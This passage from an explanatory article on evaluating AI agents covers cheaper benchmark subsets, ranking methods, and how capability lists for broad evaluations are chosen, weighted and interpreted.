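| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

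The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from the first seven benchmarks. On four of them, a typical random subset did almost as well as the filtered one. But a tester draws only one random subset and can't know whether it is a bad one, so the filter's main advantage is avoiding the worst subsets.

The filter fails on SciCode because only four of its 65 tasks fall in the band, too few to rank agents reliably. Ndzomga's headline average of 0.94 excludes SciCode; including it lowers the average to 0.91. If fewer than 10% of a benchmark's tasks fall in the band, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75%, and then to 15–85% if necessary.

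Ndzomga also tried other rules that selected the same number of tasks. Across all eight benchmarks, choosing the easiest tasks gave an average correlation of 0.89, partly because many of them were also in the middle band. Choosing the hardest tasks gave 0.64. A task that nearly every agent fails mostly adds noise to a ranking, so much of the filter's success comes from leaving out the hardest tasks.

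All these correlations are somewhat inflated, because the runs in the reduced test are also part of the full test. If the agents on Online Mind2Web were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a random 95 of the 300 tasks would still give a correlation of about 0.56 with the full score. The filter picks the tasks whose results vary most, so it would give a higher correlation, about 0.69 if those tasks had twice the variance of the rest. A fairer test would compare scores on the reduced set with scores from fresh runs of the full set.

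### Why the order survives when the scores don't

Ndzomga held agents out in five ways, always choosing the tasks without looking at the held-out agents. For each benchmark, the table uses the selection method that did best. Like the earlier $Q^2$, $R^2$ is 1 when scores are predicted perfectly and 0 when the predictions are no better than guessing the average.

| Agents held out | Rank correlation | $R^2$ for scores |
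|---|---|---|
| One agent, with training on the same scaffold only | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One agent, with training on any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, with training on earlier agents only | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

When a whole scaffold was new, the predicted ranking of agents remained fairly accurate, but the predicted scores got much worse. On Online Mind2Web, $R^2$ was negative while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. For example, if three agents score 20%, 30% and 40%, and the reduced test predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, the ranking is perfect, but every predicted score is 20 points too high and $R^2$ is −5.

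The small number of agents may also explain the low figure in the last row. A fifth of the agents on most of these benchmarks is only three to eight agents, and $R^2$ is unstable with so few. The comparison between familiar and new scaffolds is better evidence that scores degrade, although most benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

For an agent of median price, the filter saves about $190 on Online Mind2Web and $10 on τ-bench Airline. Testers must first run five to ten agents on the full benchmark, or about 15 for stable results. After that, Ndzomga advises them to report rankings instead of raw scores, run the full benchmark occasionally, and choose new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold seems low, since a typical random subset exceeded it on seven of the eight benchmarks.

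### Choosing the next task as results arrive

Ndzomga's filter fixes the tasks before a new agent starts. In what Lanctot and colleagues call active evaluation, an algorithm can change its choices as results arrive. In each round it picks one task and two agents, receives a score for each agent, and updates its ranking of all the agents. If there are $m$ agents and the tester cares about the top $k$, the error of a ranking is

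$$\text{error} = \frac{m-k}{m-1}\,E_{\text{set}} + \frac{k-1}{m-1}\,E_{\text{order}}$$

$E_{\text{set}}$ is the share of the true top $k$ missing from the reported top $k$, and $E_{\text{order}}$ is the share of pairs among the true top $k$ that the reported ranking puts in the wrong order. Suppose there are eight agents, the true top three are A, B and C, in that order, and the reported ranking begins C, A, D, B. B is missing from the reported top three, and two of the three pairs (A and C, B and C) are in the wrong order. The error is 5/7 × 1/3 + 2/7 × 2/3, or about 0.43. Lanctot and colleagues average this error over all rounds, so methods that find a good ranking quickly get a lower average error.

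One test of the algorithms used invented data for eight agents and 50 tasks, with a known true ranking and control over how much the rankings on individual tasks differed from it. Another simulated results for eight agents on the 57 Atari games, using published averages and standard deviations. These are the average errors for the top three agents over 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Invented tasks that mostly agree | Invented tasks that often disagree | Atari |
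|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging of scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo ratings, as in chess | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Choosing representative tasks | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Simple averaging did as well as any method when agents ranked similarly on most of the synthetic tasks, but it did worst of the 16 methods on Atari. An average depends on how much one agent outscores another, so a few games with very large score gaps can outweigh many with small ones. Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization consider only which agent scored higher, not by how much. Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings that conflict with as few of those results as possible.

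The Atari comparison favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, though. Nobody knows the true ranking of the Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues substituted the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings from the 57 individual games, which is almost what Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to find. Someone who cares how much better an agent is, and not just how often it is better, might reasonably prefer the average score.

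The method in the last row selects a small set of tasks that represents the others in proportion, so ten games with similar rankings count for more than one unusual game. It did best when the invented tasks ranked agents differently. On Atari it came only eleventh, even though 15 of the games had rankings far from the consensus.

Only three of the 17 methods that Lanctot and colleagues describe adapt their choice of task, and the other 14 pick tasks at random. One of the three chooses representative tasks. The other two are versions of Nash averaging, which did poorly because it favours tasks on which agents score badly. Many methods, including the one that chooses representative tasks, also begin by running every agent once on every task. This costs little with Atari, but on an expensive benchmark it would already amount to a full test. At HAL's average of $1.84 a run, one pass over the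 400 pairings of eight agents and 50 tasks would cost about $740, and the 20,000 scores produced by the study's 10,000 rounds would cost about $37,000. The study is therefore better evidence about how to combine noisy results than about how to avoid running tasks.

### Shorter runs and unfamiliar benchmarks

Three other methods also save money. Shi and colleagues use EarlyEval, which predicts whether an agent will succeed, to stop runs early. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) chooses tasks without any past results. Scales++, by Bean and colleagues, chooses questions by their cognitive demands, using ratings like those in ADeLe.

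| Source | Method | What it cuts | Typical error in score | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Stop runs early | 18–26% of steps | 0.9–2.1 points | Old runs on the same benchmark |
| Asgari and colleagues | Pick from each category in turn | 80% of tasks | 1.7–13.8 points | Task descriptions |
| Asgari and colleagues | Pick at random | 80% of tasks | 3.0–10.8 points | Nothing |
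| Bean and colleagues | Match the mix of demands | 99.5% of questions | 2.9 points | A rating of each question |

EarlyEval's savings depend on the confidence required to stop a run. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering this threshold from 95% to 75% more than doubled the savings, to 63% of steps, but raised the average error to 4.1 points. Agents were harder to predict when their scaffold was new to the program than when their model was. On Terminal-Bench, EarlyEval saved 18% of steps with new scaffolds and 25% with new models, at about the same error.

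The program ranked agents in nearly the same order as full runs, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Its predictions of success were unreliable outside SWE-bench Verified, so Shi and colleagues used only its predictions of failure to rank agents on the other benchmarks. Using only those predictions can lower an agent's score but never raise it, and good agents have more successes that can be wrongly counted as failures. With new models on Terminal-Bench, the average agent lost 2.0 points, while two of the top three lost 3.6 and 4.6. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing versions during development, and full runs for any score that a developer publishes.

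Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. One of the best, Category Partition, groups tasks by features such as their code repository, their length and whether they include an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn. In its best-known case, running GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was within 0.8 points of the rate on all 500.

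Most of that saving comes from running fewer tasks, and a random 100 would cost about the same, so the reason to choose tasks carefully is accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, the median error across 13 agents was 1.8 points with Category Partition and 3.3 with random sampling. But on USACO, Category Partition's median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. The median of these errors across the ten benchmarks was 4.3 points for Category Partition and 5.4 for random sampling, and Category Partition had the lowest error on five of the ten.

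Some of Category Partition's success on SWE-bench Verified may be luck. The method divides the benchmark into 89 groups, 30 of which contain a single task. Because it takes a task from every group, those 30 tasks make up 30% of the sample but only 6% of the benchmark. The estimate is accurate only if the over-represented tasks are about as hard as the rest. When the sample grew to half of the benchmark, Category Partition's median error rose to 2.8 points, while random sampling's fell to 1.6. Weighting each group by its size would remove this source of bias.

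A developer who wants to find failures should run the hardest tasks rather than a random sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent failed 53 of the 100 tasks that a language model rated hardest, compared with 27 of 100 chosen at random. But the harder tasks cost $80 to run instead of $45, and their results understate the agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

Asgari and colleagues also tried a version of Ndzomga's filter, choosing the tasks whose past pass rates were closest to 50%. It estimated success rates significantly less accurately than random sampling did, with a median error of 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. This is compatible with Ndzomga's results, because an agent's raw score on the filtered tasks can't be read as its score on the whole benchmark. An agent that passes most tasks in a benchmark will usually pass a smaller share of those that about half of past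 agents failed, so its raw score is too low. Ndzomga converts such scores with a formula fitted to past agents, and warns against reporting them unconverted.

Scales++ made the largest cut, but on question sets rather than agent tasks. It predicted full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of tests, from 0.5% of the questions, with an average error of 2.9 points. It selects questions by what they demand of a model. This avoids the assumption that new models will fail where old ones did, and it works for a benchmark that nobody has run yet. Agent tasks would be harder to rate because their demands depend partly on the scaffold.

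### When part of a benchmark settles a comparison

Even with a small average error, a tester may pick the worse of two agents. When Huang replayed finished benchmarks, a partial test had to settle three quarters of comparisons, give wrong verdicts in at most 5% of cases in either direction, and include enough tasks from every group, such as a repository or customer-service domain.

Huang's rule decides whether agent A beats agent B by resampling the observed results many times, and it gives a verdict only if at least 95% of the resamples agree. Meeting the conditions took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 software repair tasks, 27% of comparisons remained undecided even with 95% of the tasks.

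Testers can run a smaller share of the tasks if they care only about large differences between agents. In SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks were enough to tell whether one agent beat another by more than 5 points, and 35% were enough for a margin of 10 points. Huang advises setting the margin before the test, based on how much improvement would justify switching agents.

The rule is probably too cautious near the end if the tester only wants to know which agent would score higher on the full benchmark. An agent that leads by ten tasks with 15 still to run is very unlikely to lose, but resampling the first 285 tasks may leave the comparison undecided because it treats them as a sample from an unlimited supply. The caution makes more sense if the tester wants to know which agent is better at software repair in general.

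Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% of the full price, but it never included enough tasks from every domain. In four of the five comparisons where one agent was more than 5 points better than the other, running only the cheapest quarter failed to reveal the difference. The data cover only four agents, so these figures illustrate what can go wrong more than they estimate how often it does.

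### When a ranking isn't enough

If the shop has already decided to buy one of six agents, it only needs to know how they rank. If it might keep moving its databases by hand, it also needs to know how often the best agent succeeds. Safety thresholds also depend on the success rate. If a company promises extra safeguards once an agent can complete 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, knowing that an agent ranks first isn't enough, because it might complete 5% of them or 50%. An estimate of 17% with a typical error of 4 points wouldn't settle whether the safeguards should apply either, since the true rate could be above 20%.

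Ndzomga argues that rankings are more defensible than absolute scores, which faulty graders and unrepresentative tasks distort. Distortions that affect all agents equally don't change their ranking. But checking whether an agent meets a threshold requires an absolute score, however hard it is to measure, which is a reason to repair the tasks and graders.

A short test can show whether an agent's success rate is above or below a threshold if the rate is far from that threshold. If an agent fails all of 29 tasks drawn at random, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would pass fewer than 10% of the whole set. Showing with the same confidence that it would pass fewer than 1% takes 299 failures in a row. Both calculations require a random sample, so they don't work with tasks chosen for middling difficulty.

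A more serious weakness is that the filter drops the tasks that would first reveal a new capability, because no earlier agent has solved them and their past pass rate is zero. For example, a benchmark might have 40 tasks of medium difficulty and 30 that no agent has solved. If two new agents each pass 38 of the 40 and one also solves six of the 30, the reduced test gives both the same score. On FrontierMath Erdős, only one of five models resolved anything, so no task has a pass rate between 30% and 70% and the filter would leave nothing to run.

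The formula $p(1-p)$ doesn't justify dropping tasks that earlier agents rarely passed when testing a much stronger agent, because $p$ is the new agent's own chance of success. Suppose the new agent passes 90% of the tasks that earlier agents passed half the time. If the basic model of item response theory holds, it should pass about half of the tasks that earlier agents passed only 10% of the time. Each of these harder tasks would then provide nearly three times as much information about the new agent as each of the easier ones.

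Testers can reserve full runs for major changes, as Ndzomga recommends, and still keep most of the saving. For example, a developer who tests 20 versions with a filter that removes 60% of the tasks, then runs the full benchmark on the final version, pays for the equivalent of nine full runs instead of 20. Ndzomga also suggests treating a sudden rise in pass rates on the reduced set as a sign that a full run is due.

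That would probably catch a broad improvement, but it might miss an agent that gained only one new skill. A new scaffold or a larger token budget can reveal new capabilities in the same model, so these must also count as major changes. Adding ten randomly chosen hard tasks to every reduced test is a cheap precaution. If an agent could solve a fifth of the hard tasks, it would solve at least one of the ten about 89% of the time, and the tester would know to run the rest.

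## Deciding which capabilities a broad evaluation must cover

Adding hard tasks to a test helps only if some of them require the capability that an agent has gained. When bsuite, the suite of narrow tasks for learning agents, came out in 2019, it had no targeted experiments on hierarchical learning, in which an agent learns to divide a long task into smaller goals. Osband and colleagues call this a notable omission in a footnote. An agent could do well on all seven parts of the bsuite profile and still be poor at hierarchical learning. That would matter to the shop, because moving a database means copying tables, converting prices and checking totals, each of which has its own steps.

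Osband and colleagues didn't claim to cover even most of the important issues in reinforcement learning. They planned for a committee of researchers to meet once a year and decide which experiments to add. A committee can correct a list over time, but its members still need some reason to prefer one capability to another. Researchers have tried to base this choice on human psychology, the work people pay for, the harm an agent could do, and the models' own scores.

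### Lists from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper lists ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well on together.

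| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can therefore grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories is weak evidence about newer agents.

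Starting from an established theory makes it harder to tailor the list to a favoured system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists settled the ten-part structure before the dispute about AGI began. A developer can't drop an ability after seeing a bad result without openly revising the list. But the decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them are recent. The paper also notes that the list leaves out autonomous agency, which is a large omission for a test of agents.

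Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on a wider range of evidence, including brain imaging and studies of patients. They identified ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response, and switching between approaches. The remaining two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

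Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently. Luo and colleagues use another division, into eight capabilities, to classify reinforcement learning environments.

| Capability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | One of five parts of reasoning | Part of executive functions | A category of its own |
| Speed | A tenth of the score | Measured separately | Not listed |
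| Understanding other people | Spread over several abilities | A faculty of its own | Part of strategy and game play |
| Knowing one's own limits | Covered mainly by a test for made-up facts | A faculty of its own | Not listed |
| Controlling a body | Left out | Part of generation | A category of its own |

These choices affect the results. A slow but careful agent can lose up to 10 points under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, whereas Burnell and colleagues wouldn't count speed as a faculty, because it also depends on the hardware and the network. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct only part of the 10 points for reasoning from an agent that can't plan, although planning may decide whether it can do the shop's job at all. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, derived five headings from the weaknesses that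 recur in research on AI systems. One of them is goal-directed autonomy, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues left out.

### Comparing a system with people

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. Testers first run the system on private tasks that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

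Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but most people would fail that test themselves. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would be. So a system could fall below the median on one or two faculties and still have a profile much like an ordinary adult's.

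Nobody can run the whole protocol yet because too few tests exist. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. When announcing the framework, Burnell and colleagues also listed executive functions as a gap. In spring 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties.

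Turn Bench, a set of simple games that won the prize for executive functions, shows how hard the gaps are to fill. zxsimon describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one kind of game, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, and kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

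That looks like a failure to switch plans, which is what the game is meant to test. But the designers tried the games on only five people, too few to be representative. zxsimon also doubts whether any single prompt gets a model's best effort, and concedes that nothing yet links the scores to performance in real work. Even this narrow test was expensive to run. A game could take 20 or more turns, with the model often writing paragraphs of reasoning at each one, and the designers had to add rules for stopping games early to control the cost.

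### Whether machines have these faculties

A list of human capabilities may not suit machines. Burnell and colleagues accept this, noting that machines can have capabilities people lack, such as perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They reply that their framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They also regard the list as a starting point that researchers should revise as new capabilities appear.

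The reply deals with one version of the objection. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who treat human-level scores as evidence of human-like mechanisms. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. On a well-known decision task, other language models that were given only information about the task's structure, with no special training on it, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. A close match with human behaviour therefore doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. Burnell and colleagues can accept all of this, since they only want to know whether the system succeeds.

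But how a model does a task still matters when a tester uses its score to predict performance on other tasks. People who can hold many digits in mind also tend to reason better, and psychologists have some evidence that limits on working memory restrict reasoning. A language model might repeat a list of digits by looking back at the text, and that skill might contribute nothing to its reasoning. Its high score on the digit test would be accurate, but a tester who took the score as a measure of "working memory" would expect too much from the model on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues say that empirical work is still needed to link each faculty to real-world performance.

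*CogBattery* (2026) tests 54 models from 23 families on tasks with human data, and compares the correlations between tasks in people with those in models. If two memory tasks correlate in people but not in models, their shared label doesn't carry over to models. The study groups its tasks by the branch of psychology they come from, such as working memory or cognitive control, without assuming that each group measures one capability.

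Researchers also disagree about whether a test should let an agent use its tools. Suppose the shop's agent writes the remark about cents in a notes file and looks it up six hours later. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that internet access can turn a memory test into a search test. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search tools and very long inputs hide a missing long-term memory, and call such workarounds "capability contortions". The shop should follow the approach of Burnell and colleagues, provided the agent uses the same notes file in the test as on the job. A researcher who wants to know what the model would do without the file needs to test it that way too.

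### Lists of jobs and lists of dangers

A company that wants work done can choose what to test by starting from jobs instead of mental faculties. GDPval, a set of tasks from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in nine industries, as VentureBeat reports, and requires the documents, slides and spreadsheets that professionals produce. OpenAI chose the industries by their contribution to the US economy. The Remote Labor Index, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural designs and animated videos. What employers and clients are willing to buy determines much of what both sets cover.

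These are lists of tasks, so a tester still has to work out which capabilities they involve. One source is the US government's O*NET database, which rates occupations on 52 abilities, from memorisation to finger dexterity. But those ratings describe what a job demands of a person. Adding up long columns of figures takes a bookkeeper little stamina but a good deal of care, while a language-model agent may find each sum easy but lose track of which column it is in.

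Tests based on existing jobs would also leave out things that nobody hires people to do, such as copying oneself to another computer. Governments and developers have drawn up separate lists of dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the system. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which is similar to the EU's category of harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed it.

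Even lists of dangers depend on who writes them. A developer decides what goes into its framework and can change it. Independent experts drafted the EU code in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and developers choose whether to sign it. People who write such lists start from a harm and work out what an agent would need to cause it, so they have no reason to include a test of whether an agent remembers a customer's preferences.

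A general score can't replace tests for specific dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or engineer a pandemic pathogen could arrive before or after one that meets their definition of AGI. An agent that scores 57% overall might therefore be dangerous in a way that an agent scoring 90% is not.

### Looking for capabilities in the scores

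A tester can look for patterns in the scores of many models instead of choosing a list of capabilities in advance. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory largely by applying this method to people's scores.

Studies of AI models have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) used 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 tests and found one general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Kipnis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks and found a single factor.

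These studies can all be right about their own data, because the number of factors depends on which models a researcher includes. Suppose a model's memory and planning scores both depend on its training computation, and each also depends on something separate. Across models from tiny to huge, the shared part might have a variance of 9 and each separate part a variance of 1. The two scores then correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and a single factor captures 95% of the variation. If the researcher keeps only the leading models, which have had similar amounts of training, the shared variance might fall to 0.25 while the separate variances stay at 1. The correlation is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and one factor captures only 60% of the variation.

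Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, including one by Ilić and Gignac, which found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the computation used in training. A general factor calculated from a wide range of models may therefore largely reflect their size. Someone choosing between two leading agents needs to know how agents of similar size differ, and studies of thousands of small models provide little evidence about that.

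The results of factor analysis also depend on the choice of tests. If no test measures hearing, the analysis can't find a factor for it, and if only one does, a researcher can't distinguish hearing from the quirks of that test. Factor analysis also can't find a capability that all models have equally or all lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every other model did too, the scores wouldn't vary and so couldn't correlate with anything, and the analysis would miss the largest weakness on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

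The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks by giving each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, much as item response theory does for people and questions. It therefore assumes that capability has one dimension, so it can't be used to find out how many there are. In a table with results up to June 2026, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the index wouldn't help the shop choose between the two models, though a single index like this is useful for following progress over several years.

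| Basis for the list | Who decides | One capability it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human psychology | Psychologists, then the researchers who adapt their tests | Perception by LiDAR |
| Paid work | Employers and clients, then the researchers who select jobs | Copying itself to another computer |
| Possible harm | Developers, governments and their advisers | Remembering a customer's preferences |
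| Patterns in scores | Whoever chose the models and the tests | Anything that every tested model lacks |

### Asking a model to invent the tests

All of these lists depend on people having thought of a capability, or of a test that happens to involve it. In *Automated Capability Discovery*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used a language model to generate the tasks instead. The model, acting as a scientist, proposes a new kind of task with instructions and a way to score the answers. Another model, or a second copy of the same one, attempts the task several times. The scientist model is given a record of what has already been tried so that it can generate something different, and a filter removes ideas that are too similar to earlier ones. The method produced thousands of tasks, which the researchers sorted into dozens of areas of success and failure.

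A search like this costs less than employing experts, and it can turn up combinations that nobody would have put on a list. But the scientist model can propose only what its training leads it to consider. If it also judges the answers, it may accept a wrong answer that it would have given too. The researchers found high agreement between the automatic scores and people's judgements, which is reassuring for tasks that people can easily check.

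Sorting the tasks by topic doesn't produce a list of capabilities either. A puzzle about train timetables and one about seating plans may land in different groups even if a model fails both for the same reason. To turn the groups into capabilities, a tester would have to run the tasks on many models and see which tasks the same models fail, which brings back the difficulties of factor analysis. Automated search seems most useful for suggesting candidate capabilities, which people can then test with controlled narrow tasks.

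### How much each capability should count

Once people have listed the capabilities to test, they usually want a single overall score. Suppose agent A scores 80 on a memory task and 40 on a planning task, while agent B scores 40 and 70. A has the higher average, 60 to 55. If the tester then adds two more planning tasks that are nearly identical to the first, A's average falls to 50 and B's rises to 62.5. B now leads, although neither agent has changed and the tester has learned nothing new about them.

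Giving each capability an equal weight, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, prevents copies within a capability from having this effect. But the same problem arises in choosing the capabilities. Their list counts storing long-term memories, retrieving them, and working memory as three separate capabilities, so memory accounts for 30% of the score. Burnell and colleagues instead treat memory as one of ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

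Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to set the weights without anyone's judgement, called Nash averaging. It treats evaluation as a game between one player who mixes agents to get a high score and another who mixes tasks to keep the score low:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_{i,j} p_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score of agent $i$ on task $j$, $p_i$ is that agent's share, and $q_j$ is that task's weight. If several solutions are equally good, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. For agents A and B, the solution gives memory a weight of 3/7 and planning 4/7, and both agents score 57.1. Adding two copies of the planning task changes neither score, because the three planning tasks share the same 4/7.

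However, the player who chooses tasks always prefers hard ones. Suppose the tester adds a set of nearly impossible proofs on which A scores 2 and B scores 1. All the weight then moves to the proofs, so A wins 2 to 1 and its results on memory and planning no longer count. Lanctot and colleagues blamed this preference for hard tasks for the method's poor results in their simulations. Nash averaging also removes the tester's opinion about which tasks matter, but a shop that moves databases has good reason to have one.

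An ordinary average can also hide a complete failure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates their totals using power means, the family of averages that Zhou and colleagues used to predict success from ability profiles. Setting the exponent $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values give the weakest abilities more influence. GPT-5's total is 58% with the ordinary average (Fourati's inputs differ slightly from the published 57%), 16% with the geometric mean (the limit as $p$ approaches 0), and 0% with the harmonic mean ($p = -1$).

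The 16% depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. With the scores in the table above, substituting 1% instead would give about 39%. Nobody can measure an ability precisely enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred, yet that difference more than doubles the result. The geometric mean is also sensitive to improvements in the worst ability. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30% of the maximum, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 54%.

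Fourati suggests averaging over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the model's scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But two percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence, and he makes this comparison for only two models. A minimum score for each capability a job requires would be easier to explain. The shop could rule out any agent that forgets the unit of a price more than one time in fifty, then compare the rest on cost.

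### Why failures don't prove that a capability is absent

People may take a low score in a profile to mean that the agent lacks the capability. For dangerous capabilities, this is often the conclusion they most want, but there is an argument against it.

1. A battery has a finite number of tasks, and a tester runs them with particular instructions, scaffolds and budgets.
2. A failed run shows that the agent didn't succeed at that task under those conditions.
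3. An agent can have a capability and still fail to use it, for example because the instructions confuse it or its budget is too small.
4. So however many runs have failed, the agent might succeed at another task, or at the same task under other conditions.
5. Therefore no finite battery can show that the capability is absent.

Good evidence supports the third premise. Agents solved some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only with very large token budgets, so a tester with a smaller budget would have recorded those as failures. The fourth step follows, but only as a possibility. After ten thousand failures under varied conditions, an agent could still succeed next time, but success is unlikely on tasks of the same kind. The argument shows that testers can't be certain an agent will fail, just as engineers can't be certain a bridge will hold.

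It also applies only to evidence from behaviour. Because bsuite's DQN agent can't store earlier observations, we can be sure without testing it that it won't remember the cue in the corridor. Proving such a limit from an agent's design is much harder when the agent can reread its own transcript, write files and call other programs.

If a capability isn't on the list, nobody runs a task that tests it, so the tester has no failures to interpret.

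### Bounded claims, open searches and whole jobs

A tester can state how often an agent might succeed on a defined set of tasks, with a given scaffold and budget, instead of claiming that it can't do something. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% takes 299 straight failures on randomly drawn tasks. A rate that low may satisfy the shop, but it is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker can try many times. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

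To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%, and showing this takes about 5,800 failed runs in a row. Those runs would cost about $11,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 each, or $2.7 million at PaperBench's $466 each. The claim would cover only the scaffold and budget tested, so a better scaffold would require new runs. Bounded claims are honest and useful, but for long tasks they become unaffordable when the tolerable risk is small.

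Part of the budget can go to open-ended probing, in which people or models try whatever seems promising and record any surprise. This addresses capabilities that aren't on the list, and a rule from statistics, the Good-Turing estimate, indicates when to stop. The chance that the next probe reveals a new kind of surprise is roughly

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of probes so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. Suppose the shop reserves 600 of its 12,000 runs for probing and finds 45 kinds of surprise, 12 of them only once. The next probe has about a 2% chance of revealing another kind, so a further hundred probes would reveal about two. If $f_1$ were 120, stopping would be premature.

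The estimate assumes that later probes resemble earlier ones. If one language model proposes all of them, the estimate covers only what that model would eventually propose. Two teams working separately provide a partial check. If one finds 30 kinds of surprise, the other finds 24, and 18 are in both sets, then the total is probably about 30 × 24/18, or 40. Together they have found 36, which leaves about four undiscovered. But teams that think alike will find the same things and underestimate what remains, so it would help if one team used a different model or no model at all.

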